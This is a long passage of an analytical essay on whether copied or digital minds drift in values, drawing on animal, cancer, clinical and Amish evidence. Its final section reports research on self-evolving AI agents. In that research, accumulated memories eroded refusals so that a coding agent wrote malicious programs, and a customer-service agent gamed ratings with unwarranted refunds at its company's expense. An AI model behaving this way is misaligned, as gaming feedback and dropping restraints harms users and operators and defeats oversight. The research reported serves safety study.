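Hanson's later essay *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* predicts that the norms of digital minds would drift as human norms do. He thinks human norms change faster than they used to, while cultures vary less and face weaker selection, so norms are probably drifting away from what helps a culture survive. He cites falling fertility as one result. Digital minds made in our image would also take their norms from their culture. They would change faster in every way, but he sees no reason to expect their natural rate of drift to be very different relative to their growth. However, they could multiply until they earned only enough to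 live on, and poverty and war would then select among their cultures much more harshly.

Hanson hopes that this selection might correct the drift. From Bostrom's point of view, it might also remove any remaining eudaemonic customs, since it would favour the cultures that spread. Hanson adds that strict human control could stop digital minds from forming their own cultures, and so prolong the drift until the minds revolted. He would let their values change about as much, and in roughly the same ways, as human values would have changed without them. He offers this as a rough assessment and has no data on digital cultures. The mechanism does not require any single agent to become a fitness-maximizer on its own.

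An institution determined to prevent all this could restrict what its agents learn. Finnveden and colleagues say that if an argument repeatedly makes supervisors think an agent has been compromised, the institution could train simple systems to recognize the argument and keep everyone away from it. If it cannot settle a dilemma safely, it could choose an option that is not the best but is certain not to be catastrophic. It could also stop philosophical inquiry and, in the extreme, technological and social change. Even incoherent values could then last, because nobody would examine them closely enough to notice the incoherence.

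This is very close to the fossilized world that Bostrom rejects, and it would preserve the founders' mistakes along with their values. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill warns that fixing today's best guesses forever could build in errors that nobody can yet see. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them.

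Finnveden and colleagues see a possible alternative in institutions that resist all change except from sources they endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Such an institution would have to distinguish honest reflection from drift, using checks that work less well as agents learn more. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, though they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilization could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating completely. If a civilization keeps learning, its stability depends heavily on how well supervisors can read an agent's thoughts, which Finnveden and colleagues consider significantly uncertain.

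## Animals and cells with the same genome and different characters

Biologists can test the assumption, which Bostrom attacked, that copying without error is enough to preserve a character, because they can raise many animals from one genome. If copying the genome faithfully fixed an animal's character, these animals would behave alike when raised alike. In several experiments they did not, and the differences grew with age. The researchers measured behavior such as how widely a mouse roams and how fast a fish swims. None of them measured values, so the results cannot show whether an agent could lose a value such as a love of music.

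### Mice that drifted apart in one enclosure

Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reprints a 2013 paper by Freund and colleagues, who kept forty female mice for three months in one large enclosure with several levels, connecting tubes and nesting boxes. The mice came from an inbred strain, so they were almost identical genetically. New mutations would account for only eight to twelve single-letter differences across the whole genome. Each mouse carried a radio tag, and twenty antennas recorded where it went.

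To measure exploration, the researchers used what they called roaming entropy. If *p*ᵢ is the share of its time that a mouse spends near antenna *i*, the basic formula is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

A mouse that stays at one antenna scores zero, and one that divides its time equally among all twenty gets the maximum score of ln 20, or about 3. A mouse that runs constantly around one corner still scores low, because the measure depends on how evenly the mouse covers the territory.

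The researchers added up each mouse's scores over four successive periods. Between the first period and the last, the variance of these running totals rose by a factor of 22. Some of this rise comes from the adding, since if every mouse had repeated its first score, the totals would have quadrupled and their variance would have risen sixteenfold. The larger rise means the mice must have differed more in the later periods than in the first. A mouse's first score also did not reliably predict how fast its total would rise afterwards, so ranking the mice in the first weeks would have revealed little about their final ranking.

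Mice that had covered more territory had also grown more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. The correlation was 0.46, so roaming accounted for about a fifth of the variation in new neurons. The correlation does not show whether roaming produced the neurons or the neurons encouraged roaming.

Later work supports the divergence. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* followed 38 females for 12 weeks in a similar enclosure. Some kept exploring widely, while others explored less over time. *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* (Körholz, Zocher and colleagues, 2018) compared 40 mice in such housing with 40 in standard cages and found that the richer housing increased variability in only some traits.

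The mice may have differed from the start. *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* reports that in mice without genetic diversity, differences in maternal care correlated with differences in the pups' behaviour. The forty mice also lived together, so each was part of the others' environment. For example, a mouse that took over a good nesting box would have left fewer good boxes for the rest.

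Competition can amplify the effects of such accidents. *Sex-specific competitive social feedback amplifies the role of early life contingency* compares genetically identical male and female mice living freely. The males competed for territory, and early good or bad luck set them on different, self-reinforcing paths. The females did not compete in this way and showed no such pattern. Michael Sheehan, the study's senior author, told The Public's Radio in *Survival of the luckiest* that females also have good and bad days, but these "don't rack up over time in quite the same way".

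According to the preprint, this limits natural selection, because a male that succeeds through luck has no better genes to pass on than a male that fails. Uploads would not have this limit, because their copies inherit acquired traits.

### Clonal fish from the day of birth

The Amazon molly is an all-female fish whose young are clones of their mother. Mothers give no care after birth, so researchers can isolate the young on their first day to rule out the influence of other fish. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, raised some newborn mollies alone, in compartments separated by sponge, and kept others with siblings for their first 7 or 28 days before isolating them. At seven weeks, the researchers placed each of the 94 fish in an empty round tank four times and measured how far it swam in five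 minutes each time.

Biologists describe consistent individual differences by their repeatability,

*R* = *V*(among) / (*V*(among) + *V*(within))

where *V*(among) is the variance between individuals and *V*(within) is the variance of one individual from trial to trial. If all the fish had the same character, *R* would be zero, however erratically each one swam. It came out at about 0.3, and fish that had grown up alone differed from one another as much as those that had lived in groups. The amount of variation resembled what the researchers had seen in a related species that is not clonal. Isolation was not perfect, since water and smells passed through the sponge, and no two compartments could offer exactly the same conditions.

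In *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) photographed 26 isolated mollies every three seconds during the day for ten weeks to find out when the differences begin. Swimming speed already had a repeatability of 0.65 on the first day of life. The differences between the fish then grew, but unlike in the mouse enclosure, the early ones lasted, and a fish that was fast in its first week still tended to be fast in its tenth. Briefly observing a young fish therefore gave information about its later behaviour that its genome could not, because all the genomes were the same.

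Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026), in *Born This Way*, tested whether danger would change this pattern. They tracked 107 clonal mollies for four weeks from birth. Some lived in water from the tank of a predatory cichlid. The researchers fed the cichlid a small molly twice a week so that the water would also carry chemical alarm signals. The fish in this water swam more slowly and spent more time near shelter than the others, but they differed among themselves just as much. A strong pressure on all of them thus shifted their average behavior without making them more alike.

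The two experiments gave different results on whether a fish's mother helps explain its speed. In the 2022 study, which used eight mothers, the mother's identity did not explain differences in speed. Gallagher and colleagues used thirteen mothers and found that the mother's identity explained about 66% of the variance in speed, but only 2% of the variance in the use of shelter. Their sample was larger, but the estimate for speed is still imprecise, with a plausible range from 37% to 89%. A mother's own behavior predicted neither trait in her young. She may have passed on hormones, nutrients or chemical marks on her DNA. This resembles Freitas and Merkle's example of a faulty robot arm that builds more faulty arms, because a difference passes from parent to copy although the instructions are the same.

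Gallagher and colleagues conclude that individuality begins before birth. Mothers affected their offspring's speed, which supports this conclusion for that trait. But consistent differences between sibling fish started small and increased over the four weeks, as they would if chance events after birth had caused them. The two findings are compatible, because a small difference at birth may lead to different experiences that enlarge it.

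### Differences that a brain scan would contain

Nobody knows what first makes genetically identical animals differ. *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila*, a study of genetically identical fruit flies, lists possible causes ranging from the random motion of molecules to how full the food container was. *Family-based selection* cites a finding that 23% of genes differed in activity among identical flies raised in essentially the same way. It also reports that slight differences between the left and right wiring of certain neurons predict how an individual fly orients itself towards objects.

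The wiring result shows that a trait can be missing from the genome and still be visible in the finished brain. This matters for uploads because a scan of an adult brain already includes the effects of decades of accidents, so those accidents don't disrupt the founders' plans. If the founders choose a gentle cellist, each copy of her starts out gentle, regardless of what caused her gentleness.

Accidents after the scan could still make copies diverge. *Learning is a fundamental source of individuality* found that genetically identical animals in a learning task became more different from one another with every decision they made. Neither leftover genetic differences nor different reactions to electric shock explained this. Each choice affects what an animal learns, which affects its next choice. Two copies of the cellist that take different first jobs could diverge by the same process.

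These animals became bolder, slower or more settled, and nothing suggests that development pushed them towards spreading as much as possible. The experiments support Bostrom's claim that copies can become different, but they do not rule out the objection that few of the possible differences would make an agent a fitness-maximizer.

### When a character waits for a condition

Some differences between genetically identical animals depend predictably on their circumstances. A desert locust that lives alone avoids other locusts. A few hours of crowding make it seek them out, and continued crowding changes its colour and shape and prepares it to join a swarm. Spadefoot toads breed in short-lived desert ponds, where most tadpoles eat debris and algae. Some of those that eat shrimp or other tadpoles grow larger jaw muscles and become cannibals. Zipple, Vogt and Sheehan (2024), in *Genetically identical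 mice express alternative reproductive tactics depending on social conditions*, released identical laboratory mice into a large outdoor enclosure to compete for territories. The males' tactics depended on the competition they faced.

A newly hatched locust shows no swarming behaviour, but it is already disposed to swarm because it has a mechanism that produces the behaviour when other locusts surround it, much as the cleaner fish has a rule for when to change sex. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, the mechanism is in the starting state *x*(0) and the update rule *f*, and the crowd comes from the input *I*.

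A maker can therefore call swarming "absent at design time" only in the sense that a new locust does not show it. The locust is already disposed to swarm under some circumstances. Likewise, any agent that later converts without changing its own workings was already disposed to convert, since its starting state and update rule led to conversion under the inputs it received. Only an enhancement or an exchange of modules could produce a character for which the original agent had no disposition.

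For an unmodified upload, then, what matters is how hard the disposition is to find. Evolved rules are comparatively easy to find because they respond to conditions that many ancestors met, such as crowding or a certain diet, and nearly every member of the species responds in much the same way. Testers who crowd a few locusts will learn how the rest behave when crowded. Testing a few of the forty mice would not reveal as much about the others. Any of them might have become a wide roamer, and which ones did may have depended on a long series of small events. Testers would have to reproduce the series that brings out this kind of disposition in order to find it.

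A badly designed test can miss even an evolved rule. If the founders ran every copy of the cellist alone, they would miss any disposition that appears only in a crowd, such as a colony of a million copies. The test conditions therefore need to include competition, scarcity and large numbers, because the copies will face all three.

A conditional change may also be reversible. Locusts that live alone again gradually lose their swarming habits. If competition had changed uploads in this way, better conditions might bring their old interests back, as they would for agents that had only suppressed those interests. But some changes, such as those in tumours, persist after their cause has gone.

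### Cells that multiply at the body's expense

The cells of a body share one genome but have very different characters. A nerve cell differs from a liver cell because different genes are active in each. When cells divide, they can pass these patterns of gene activity, which biologists call epigenetic, to their daughter cells. Most cells also limit their own growth in ways that keep the body alive. In cancer, a lineage of cells escapes these limits and multiplies in a way that harms the body. Cancer is a close biological parallel to a convert whose copies spread through a colony.

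However, most cancers are weak evidence for Bostrom's argument because they involve mutations, which he set aside. A better test is whether a cell lineage can turn cancerous while its genes stay intact.

Parreno, Loubiere and colleagues (2024), in *Transient loss of Polycomb components induces an epigenetic cancer fate*, ran this test in fruit flies. Polycomb proteins keep genes switched off when a cell should not be using them, including genes that guide early development. The researchers bred flies in which warmth blocks production of one of these proteins, called PH, in the larval tissue that becomes the eye. They moved young larvae from 18 °C to 29 °C for 24 hours and then back. PH disappeared within those 24 hours and returned to normal within 48 hours of cooling.

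Every eye tissue given this treatment became a tumour. The researchers repeated the treatment at least three times, with 150 tissues each time. The cells kept multiplying, lost their orderly arrangement and failed to mature into eye cells, although PH had returned to its normal level. Larvae kept at 18 °C throughout developed normally. So did larvae that went through the same temperature change but lost the product of a gene that eyes do not need, which rules out heat as the cause.

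To look for mutations that could explain the tumours, Parreno and colleagues then sequenced the DNA of twelve tumour samples, some from temporary and some from lasting loss of PH, and four normal samples. About 93% of the small variants they found were too rare within their sample to have driven growth in the whole tissue. None of the more common variants appeared in all twelve tumours, and no gene carried harmful changes in all of them. A different mutation could still have driven each tumour, but abnormal copying of DNA had begun throughout the tissue within 24 hours, so such mutations would have had to arise in very many cells at almost the same time.

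The proposed explanation is a feedback loop. While PH was missing, genes for a growth-signalling system called JAK–STAT switched on. This system activates a protein, STAT92E, which probably bound near some of these genes and held them open. The system also switched on *zfh1*, a gene that stops cells from maturing. When PH returned, it restored about three-quarters of the disturbed gene activity, but the loop kept running. Blocking either STAT92E or *zfh1* together with PH produced smaller tumours and let some cells mature, as the explanation predicts.

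The tumours kept growing when the researchers transplanted pieces into the abdomens of adult flies at 18 °C, a temperature at which PH stayed available, and then moved the tissue to new hosts more than ten times. Over successive transplants, the tissue took hold in a larger share of hosts, spread to distant organs and shortened the hosts' lives. Parreno and colleagues acknowledge that mutations may have contributed to this later progress, so the evidence for cancer without driver mutations comes from how the tumours began.

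*A tumor-suppressive role of the PRC1 Polycomb epigenetic complex* found that tumours also formed in adult flies when gut cells lost a related pair of proteins for 24 or 48 hours. Two days of loss was almost as effective as two weeks. The commentary *Cancer can be a purely epigenetic disorder* suggested that the immaturity of larval cells helps explain why a brief disturbance can permanently misdirect them. The adult gut cells were progenitors, which still divide to replace others, so the result may not hold for fully mature cells. According to *Evidence of Epigenetic Oncogenesis*, observing the first stages of a tumour in mice without cancer-causing mutations remains extremely difficult. In people, the evidence so far is only correlational. Patients with several kinds of cancer tend to do worse when the genes for such proteins are less active.

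The experiment matters for Bostrom's argument because it shows that a lineage can change character even when its instructions are copied accurately. A checksum computed from the DNA would not have detected the change in these tumour cells. The cells also passed the change on to their descendants, and more accurate copying would only have preserved the new character better.

The experiment gives less support to his doubts about prediction. All the treated tissues became tumours, so anyone who knew the first results could have forecast the later ones. The cells changed because the researchers removed PH, a protein that keeps cells in their proper roles, which is more like a botched enhancement than ordinary growth or experience. A check of the cells' current state would also have found the problem, since 446 places in the genome stayed unusually open after PH had returned.

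Tumour cells also do not meet the definition of a fitness-maximizer. They do not adapt their methods to spread as far as possible, and a tumour normally dies with the body it kills. These tumours survived for months because people moved them to new hosts.

Restoring the protein did not stop the tumours. Similarly, ending the hardship that changed an upload in a colony might come too late to undo the change. Resetting the upload to a state saved before the hardship would avoid this problem.

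### What a genome reveals about a person

Bostrom mentioned that parents could screen embryos for unwanted mutations. Such a test works well for a disease that one known variant causes. Character depends on thousands of variants, each with a tiny effect, and geneticists combine them in a polygenic score:

*S* = Σ *β*ⱼ*x*ⱼ

Here *x*ⱼ is the number of copies of variant *j* that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and *β*ⱼ is the average difference each copy makes, estimated from large numbers of people. For personality traits, such scores have so far accounted for at most a few per cent of the differences between people. For years of schooling they account for somewhat more than a tenth, but part of that reflects the homes in which people with certain genes tend to grow up.

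Parents could achieve little by selecting embryos with such a score, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the score explains 2% of the variance in a trait such as kindness. The score varies about half as much, in variance, among embryos of the same parents as among unrelated people, so it explains differences among the embryos equal to only 1% of the trait's variance, or a standard deviation of 0.1 on the trait's scale. The best of ten embryos scores on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing it would raise the expected trait by about 0.15 of a standard deviation. If there were only two embryos and both grew up, the one with the higher score would be the kinder person about 53% of the time.

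Larger samples will improve the scores only up to a limit. Identical twins have the same genome, and usually the same home, yet their answers to personality questionnaires typically correlate at only 0.4 to 0.5. Even the best possible prediction from the genome would therefore leave at least half of the measured variation unexplained, though some of that is error in the questionnaires.

Genes still matter a great deal. Sweep, Royauté and Dochtermann (2026), in *Genetic and environmental sources of behavioural individuality*, found that the variance in behaviour between individuals was about three times as large among crickets from a genetically varied population as among highly inbred crickets. If the variance among the inbred crickets is what remains without genetic differences, a perfect reading of the genome could account for up to two-thirds of the lasting differences in the varied population.

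Founders who scan an adult can look at how she has behaved for forty years, including under pressure, which is a better guide than her genome. But her record and the polygenic score share a weakness, because both come from lives under present conditions. The weights *β*ⱼ describe what variants do in people who age, raise children and cannot copy themselves, so a variant that affects behaviour only among uploads would have a weight of zero. Similarly, a geneticist who had studied only solitary locusts would find no variant that predicts swarming, because none of those locusts would have swarmed.

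## People whose motives change through maturation, illness, drugs or culture

People, unlike the mice, fish and tumour cells, can tell researchers what they want and what they used to want, so human evidence comes closer to the values that Bostrom cared about. But researchers are not allowed to raise a thousand genetically identical people or injure a child as an experiment, so most of the evidence comes from illness, the side effects of medicines, and communities whose members chose or inherited their way of life.

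### Motives that appear on schedule

A newborn has no sexual desire and no wish to raise a child. Most people develop sexual desire at puberty, and many come to want to raise a child some years later. Puberty begins when the brain starts to release a hormone in pulses. The ovaries or testes respond by making sex hormones, which act on the brain. Some people inherit a fault in this signal and do not go through puberty unless doctors supply the hormones.

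The genome specifies the machinery of puberty long before its effects are visible, but it doesn't fix when puberty happens. In parts of Europe, the average age at which girls had their first period fell from about 16 or 17 in the mid-nineteenth century to about 13 in the late twentieth, mostly because they were better fed and healthier. Genes could not have changed enough in so few generations to explain the drop.

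Sexual and parental motives are the best human evidence that growth can add a motive that was absent at birth and helps its owner reproduce. However, these motives are easy to foresee because nearly everyone develops them, and no upload will inherit a developmental program that makes it start wanting to copy itself at a set stage. The motives that emerge at puberty and parenthood also include much of what Bostrom wanted to preserve, such as love between partners and devotion to children.

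Personality changes more gradually. Psychologists who question the same people over many years find that, on average, adults become more conscientious, more agreeable and emotionally steadier between early adulthood and middle age. Estimates of the total change range from about a fifth of a standard deviation to a full one, depending on the trait and the method. The increases in agreeableness and emotional stability count against Bostrom's worry, but young adults also tend to become more assertive and harder-working, which might help them compete.

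Some people may change in the opposite direction from the average. In adults, personality scores taken several years apart typically correlate at about 0.6 or 0.7. If the correlation is 0.7, about one in six of the people who start one standard deviation above average in agreeableness will later score below the average for their age. Part of that change is error in the questionnaires, and even a real fall in agreeableness is far from a complete change of motives. These studies also measure habits of feeling and conduct rather than what people value for its own sake. They cover at most a human lifetime, so they provide no evidence about a mind that has been working for two hundred years.

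### Damage that shows years later

The prefrontal cortex helps people weigh consequences and restrain themselves. Neurologists have described two young adults who suffered damage to it before they were sixteen months old. A vehicle hit one of them, a girl, at fifteen months. She seemed to recover within days, and nobody noticed anything unusual until she was three, when punishment had little effect on her. By adolescence she was stealing, lying constantly and abusing other people. The other, a boy, had a brain tumour removed at three months. He had only mild difficulties in his first years at school, but after graduating he ran up large debts, stole, and sometimes assaulted people.

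Neither patient showed guilt or could make realistic plans, although both had normal intelligence. Their siblings, raised in the same stable homes, were well adjusted. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality*, which describes another patient injured as a child, suggests that the full effects may appear only once the brain has matured somewhat and other people expect more of the child. An examiner testing the girl's behaviour at age two would probably have found nothing wrong.

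People who suffer similar damage as adults also make poor decisions and behave badly towards others, but they can still state the social rules they learned earlier, and they seldom steal or attack anyone. The two patients injured in infancy lacked much of this knowledge and reasoned about moral dilemmas mainly in terms of avoiding punishment, as ten-year-olds commonly do. In later tests with simple invented scenarios, patients with childhood damage were more willing than comparison participants to approve of breaking moral rules or hurting someone for their own benefit. Patients injured as adults rejected such acts, as healthy people do.

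Values learned before an injury therefore seem to offer some protection. If so, an upload of an adult cellist might withstand a botched enhancement better than an artificial agent that had not yet learned its values. Patients injured in infancy are also an imperfect example of conversion, because they may never have acquired the values that a converted agent would lose.

Too few cases have been recorded to show how often early damage has these effects. When the neurologists described the two patients, they knew of only two other recorded cases of early frontal damage. Doctors also tend to learn of such patients because they behave badly, which is how two further adults with early damage came to psychiatrists' attention. Someone with the same injury who grew up without trouble would have had little reason to see a specialist, and would be missing from the record.

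### Drugs that strengthen particular wants

Evidence about drugs comes from far more people. Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and in learning from rewards. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that act on the same receptors as dopamine. Some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, a German clinical guideline, defines an impulse control disorder as a failure to resist an impulse or drive to do something that harms the person or others.

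The largest survey, by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues, covered 3,090 patients. The medical news outlet MDedge reported these early results from a conference:

| Current disorder | Taking an agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |
| Compulsive gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |

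The full study, published in 2010, put gambling problems at 5.0% of all patients. That is higher than the early rate for either group, so the gambling row is unreliable. The overall difference has held up better. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found such disorders in 15.4% of patients on agonists in Luxembourg and 6.9% of the others.

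These surveys count people who have a disorder at one moment, so they miss many who develop one later or have recovered. *Data from: Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol, 2019) describes 411 patients whom specialists interviewed every year for up to five years. Among patients with no disorder at the start, an estimated 52% of those who had ever taken an agonist developed a disorder within five years, compared with 12% of those who never had. Few patients had never taken an agonist, so the 12% figure could plausibly be anywhere between 5% and 30%. Higher doses and longer treatment were each associated with more disorders.

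Estimates also depend on what researchers count. In *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder*, 42 of 90 Brazilian patients reported symptoms on a screening questionnaire, but people with symptoms do not necessarily have a disorder. Some counts may also be too low, since *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* cites evidence that few patients mention these problems unless someone asks.

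None of these studies assigned the drugs at random, and patients who take agonists may differ from those who don't. Doctors tend to prescribe agonists to younger patients, and *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* found that patients with these disorders had typically fallen ill younger. But the disease alone is unlikely to be the cause, because newly diagnosed patients who had not yet taken any medicine reported compulsive behaviour about as often as healthy people did. For instance, 1.2% of them reported gambling symptoms, compared with 0.7% of the healthy group.

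Doctors also often use agonists to treat tumours of the pituitary gland. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders* (Bilbao, Serralunga and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of people with these tumours. The odds of an impulse-control disorder were about 2.4 times as high among those who took an agonist. The increase was clear for compulsive sexual behaviour and punding (repeating a pointless task for hours), but uncertain for gambling and shopping. Every study in the analysis had a serious risk of confounding, and in several the untreated patients were much older.

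Bilbao and colleagues found no clear difference on a questionnaire that measures impulsiveness as a general trait. This fits the idea that the drugs strengthen the pull of particular rewards without changing a person's whole character, although modest changes in the trait remain possible. The guideline's definition also fits this idea, because someone who fails to resist an impulse usually still has some reason to resist it. Such a patient is more like an upload whose love of music has been overridden than like one that has lost that love.

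If the old values survive, stopping the drug should help. In Corvol's cohort, the disorders gradually disappeared after patients stopped taking agonists. But in *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, Wirth, Goetsch and colleagues report that 54% of 78 affected patients still had a disorder after an average of about four years. However, the patients' doctors considered withdrawing the agonist in only 19% of these patients, and cutting the dose by more than half in 13%. Many of the others may have stayed on enough of the drug to sustain the disorder. The affected patients were also more likely to have psychiatric illnesses from the start, which could have made recovery harder.

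Doctors can predict a group's risk much better than one patient's outcome. Earlier impulse problems and an impulsive personality were more common among those who developed a disorder, but about half of the patients on agonists in Corvol's cohort went five years without one. According to *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease*, doctors had prescribed the newer agonists for several years before anyone established their connection to these disorders, and it is still unclear why it took so long. Guardians who rely on an agent to report changes in its own motives might be just as slow to notice them.

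### Whether weaker restraint helps anyone spread

The patients on agonists did not become better competitors. Gambling and compulsive buying cost them money, and sexual compulsion in people in their sixties rarely produces children. In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, almost 15% of patients reported hobbyism, an excessive devotion to a pastime, and it was more common among those taking agonists than among those who had never taken them. An upload that painted all day could go bankrupt, but it would have kept the kind of interest that Bostrom feared uploads would lose.

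The two young adults with early brain damage fared no better. Neither could keep a job, and both depended on their parents for money. In a card game, both kept choosing from decks that offered large immediate rewards but led to larger losses later, which healthy players learn to avoid. Their aggression was impulsive rather than aimed at a goal, and their attempts to hide what they had done were childish. They lacked the patience and planning that a fitness-maximizer would need.

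However, both had a child by the age of 23. The woman was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs, and the man did not support his child. We can't infer birth rates from two cases, but where grandparents or the state will raise a neglected child, someone who can't plan can still have descendants. An upload that had to earn the money for each copy could not spread this way.

Medical evidence is also biased towards harmful changes. By definition, an impulse control disorder harms the patient or someone else. If an agonist made a salesman love his work so much that he doubled his income and gave up his friends, he might never seek treatment, and a survey of gambling, shopping, sex and eating would miss him. The clinical studies therefore cannot rule out useful changes of motive, but they do show that a chemical can strengthen some wants enough to override others. A similar change that made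 an upload crave paid work might help the upload spread.

Even then, a compulsion would be far from a stable competitive character. Someone who cannot stop working may ignore better opportunities, lose customers or break down. None of the clinical studies followed people whose altered motives made them steadily more successful, so they give no estimate of how often that happens.

### Enhancement on purpose

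Bostrom also suspected that agents might change in unforeseen ways when they enhanced their own minds. People have few ways to enhance theirs. In trials with healthy adults, stimulants such as methylphenidate and modafinil have produced small gains on some tests of attention and memory and none on others. Practice at memory games makes people better at those games but helps little with anything else.

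These null results offer little reassurance, because a drug that barely improves thinking can't show what would happen to someone whose thinking improved enormously. The trials also tend to be short and seldom measure whether participants have come to care about different things, so they could miss a small loss of interest in music or friendship.

Schooling is a stronger enhancement, and it lasts for years. Each extra year appears to raise intelligence test scores by one to five points. Bostrom cites a finding that university-educated women had 35% lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of education. That comparison cannot establish that education reduced their wish for children, because women who want small families may study for longer, and early motherhood may cut an education short. Among uploads, education could instead increase reproductive fitness, because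 it raises income, which pays for copies.

### Ideas about family size

Bostrom thought that if technology and society stopped changing, people might evolve a direct desire for descendants or an instinctive dislike of birth control. He added that culture might have a similar effect sooner, through ideas that favour large families and forbid contraception. His main example is the Hutterites, a communal Christian group in North America. He reports that they opposed all birth control, regarded high fertility as a sign of divine blessing, and averaged nine births per woman, a figure from research published in 1953. Hutterite families have since become much smaller, so even a community that sets itself apart can move away from the ideas that made it grow.

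The Amish, another Christian group in North America with roots in the same religious movement, have kept larger families. In round figures, an Amish woman has about six children, and about 85% of the children join the church as adults, although both numbers vary between settlements. Very few outsiders join, so the group's growth depends on the product that Arenberg and colleagues used, daughters per woman times the fraction who stay. About 49% of newborns are girls, so six children include about 2.9 daughters. Ignoring the few who die young, each woman is replaced in the next generation by

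2.9 × 0.85 ≈ 2.5

women who stay. With 28 years between generations, the group doubles about every 21 years. This agrees well with counts of the Amish population, which grew from roughly 180,000 in 2000 to about 400,000 in the mid-2020s.

People leaving the group slow its growth only slightly. If every child stayed, the population would double about every 18 years. With six children per woman, the group would shrink only if fewer than about 34% of children stayed. With nine children per woman, as among the Hutterites of the 1950s, it could grow even if only a quarter stayed. In the two-type population model, these departures correspond to a return flow too weak to offset a growth advantage.

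Almost none of the growth in the Amish population comes from adults who convert to a life of having large families. Most members learned that way of life as children, and most of the adults who change move towards smaller families. New ideas can therefore reduce an agent's fitness as easily as they increase it. Among the general population of rich countries, cultural changes over the past two centuries have mostly led people to have fewer children.

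Factors other than persuasion also affect the retention figure. Amish schooling normally ends at about fourteen, which makes it harder to earn a living elsewhere, and those who leave after baptism may be shunned by their families. Restless children may be more likely to leave, and the remaining population would then find Amish life easier. Comparing people who stayed with people who left cannot separate these influences. Separating them would require an experiment that assigned children to communities at random.

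The Amish are not fitness-maximizers either. Their beliefs lead them to have many children within marriage, but they do not look for every way to leave more descendants, and they turn down technology that could make them richer. They also keep much that Bostrom wanted to protect, including friendship, singing, shared meals and time with their children. Their way of life spreads quickly in a country that gives them peace, markets for their goods and modern medicine. It might not spread at all in an economy where uploads had to pay for every hour of running time.

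## Experiments on AI agents that learn from their own experience

A researcher can save an AI agent, put a running copy through some experience, and compare the result with the saved original, which is impossible with a person. Most of the agents in these experiments use a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, set during training. The agent's initial configuration consists of these weights and the software and instructions around them.

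An agent that learns from experience may start to behave differently because it has acquired a new aim, because it has lost a restraint on something it could always do, or because experience has brought out a pattern already in its weights. Any of these changes could matter to Bostrom's argument, but only if the changed agent also behaved in ways that helped it spread, and few of the experiments test that. Many of them count how often an agent refuses harmful requests, which does not measure eudaemonic character. A program could refuse every such request without being conscious or caring about anything, and a person with eudaemonic interests, such as a devoted cellist, might agree to help a thief.

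### Agents that change as they work

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that improve themselves through their own work. They use the word "misevolution" for cases in which this has harmful effects that nobody intended. Four parts of an agent can change: its language model, its memory of past tasks, the tools it writes or downloads, and its workflow, which determines what steps it runs and in what order. If *θ* stands for all four parts, then after each task

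*θ*′ = *f*(*θ*, *τ*, *r*)

where *τ* is the record of what the agent did and *r* is the feedback. Sandberg and Bostrom's equation for an upload has the same form, with experience as the input.

The memory experiment did not change the model's weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent running on the large open model Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and condense what it learned into written strategies. They then asked it to write malicious programs, with the strategies in its prompt. Without the strategies, the agent refused 99.4% of these requests, and attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time. With them, it refused 54.4%, and attacks succeeded 20.6% of the time. In the remaining quarter of cases, it did not refuse, but its code did not count as a successful attack.

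The agent seems to have lost a restraint. A model that can write ordinary programs can already write many malicious ones, and the agent still wrote them only when someone asked. The comparison does not show which feature of the strategies mattered, since any long block of technical advice might have weakened the refusals. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, refusals rose to 66.9% and successful attacks fell to 13.1%. Deleting the strategies should fully restore the original agent, because its weights never changed, but the agent would also lose what it had learned about repairing software.

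A simulated customer-service agent changed more suddenly. Shao and colleagues ran it for 100 rounds and tested it with ten requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, according to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to win good ratings, at the company's expense.

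To test more models, the researchers wrote 40 short work histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. With such a history in memory, seven leading models behaved unsafely in about 72% of cases on average. They never did so without one. In one case, an agent giving medical help told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. The test measured how easily a misleading history can redirect a model, but not how often agents would build up such histories on their own.

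The service agent may have found a new way to earn good ratings without acquiring a new aim, since its feedback already counted a good rating as success. But if a company made more copies of its best-rated agents, ratings would become a form of fitness, and an agent that gave away refunds would multiply until someone noticed the losses.

Changes to the model itself came more gradually. In one method, a model sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Over 200 training steps, its answers to harmful requests became steadily less safe, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Brief safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training. An agent that learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures stopped avoiding phishing websites and carried out harmful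 instructions it had previously refused.

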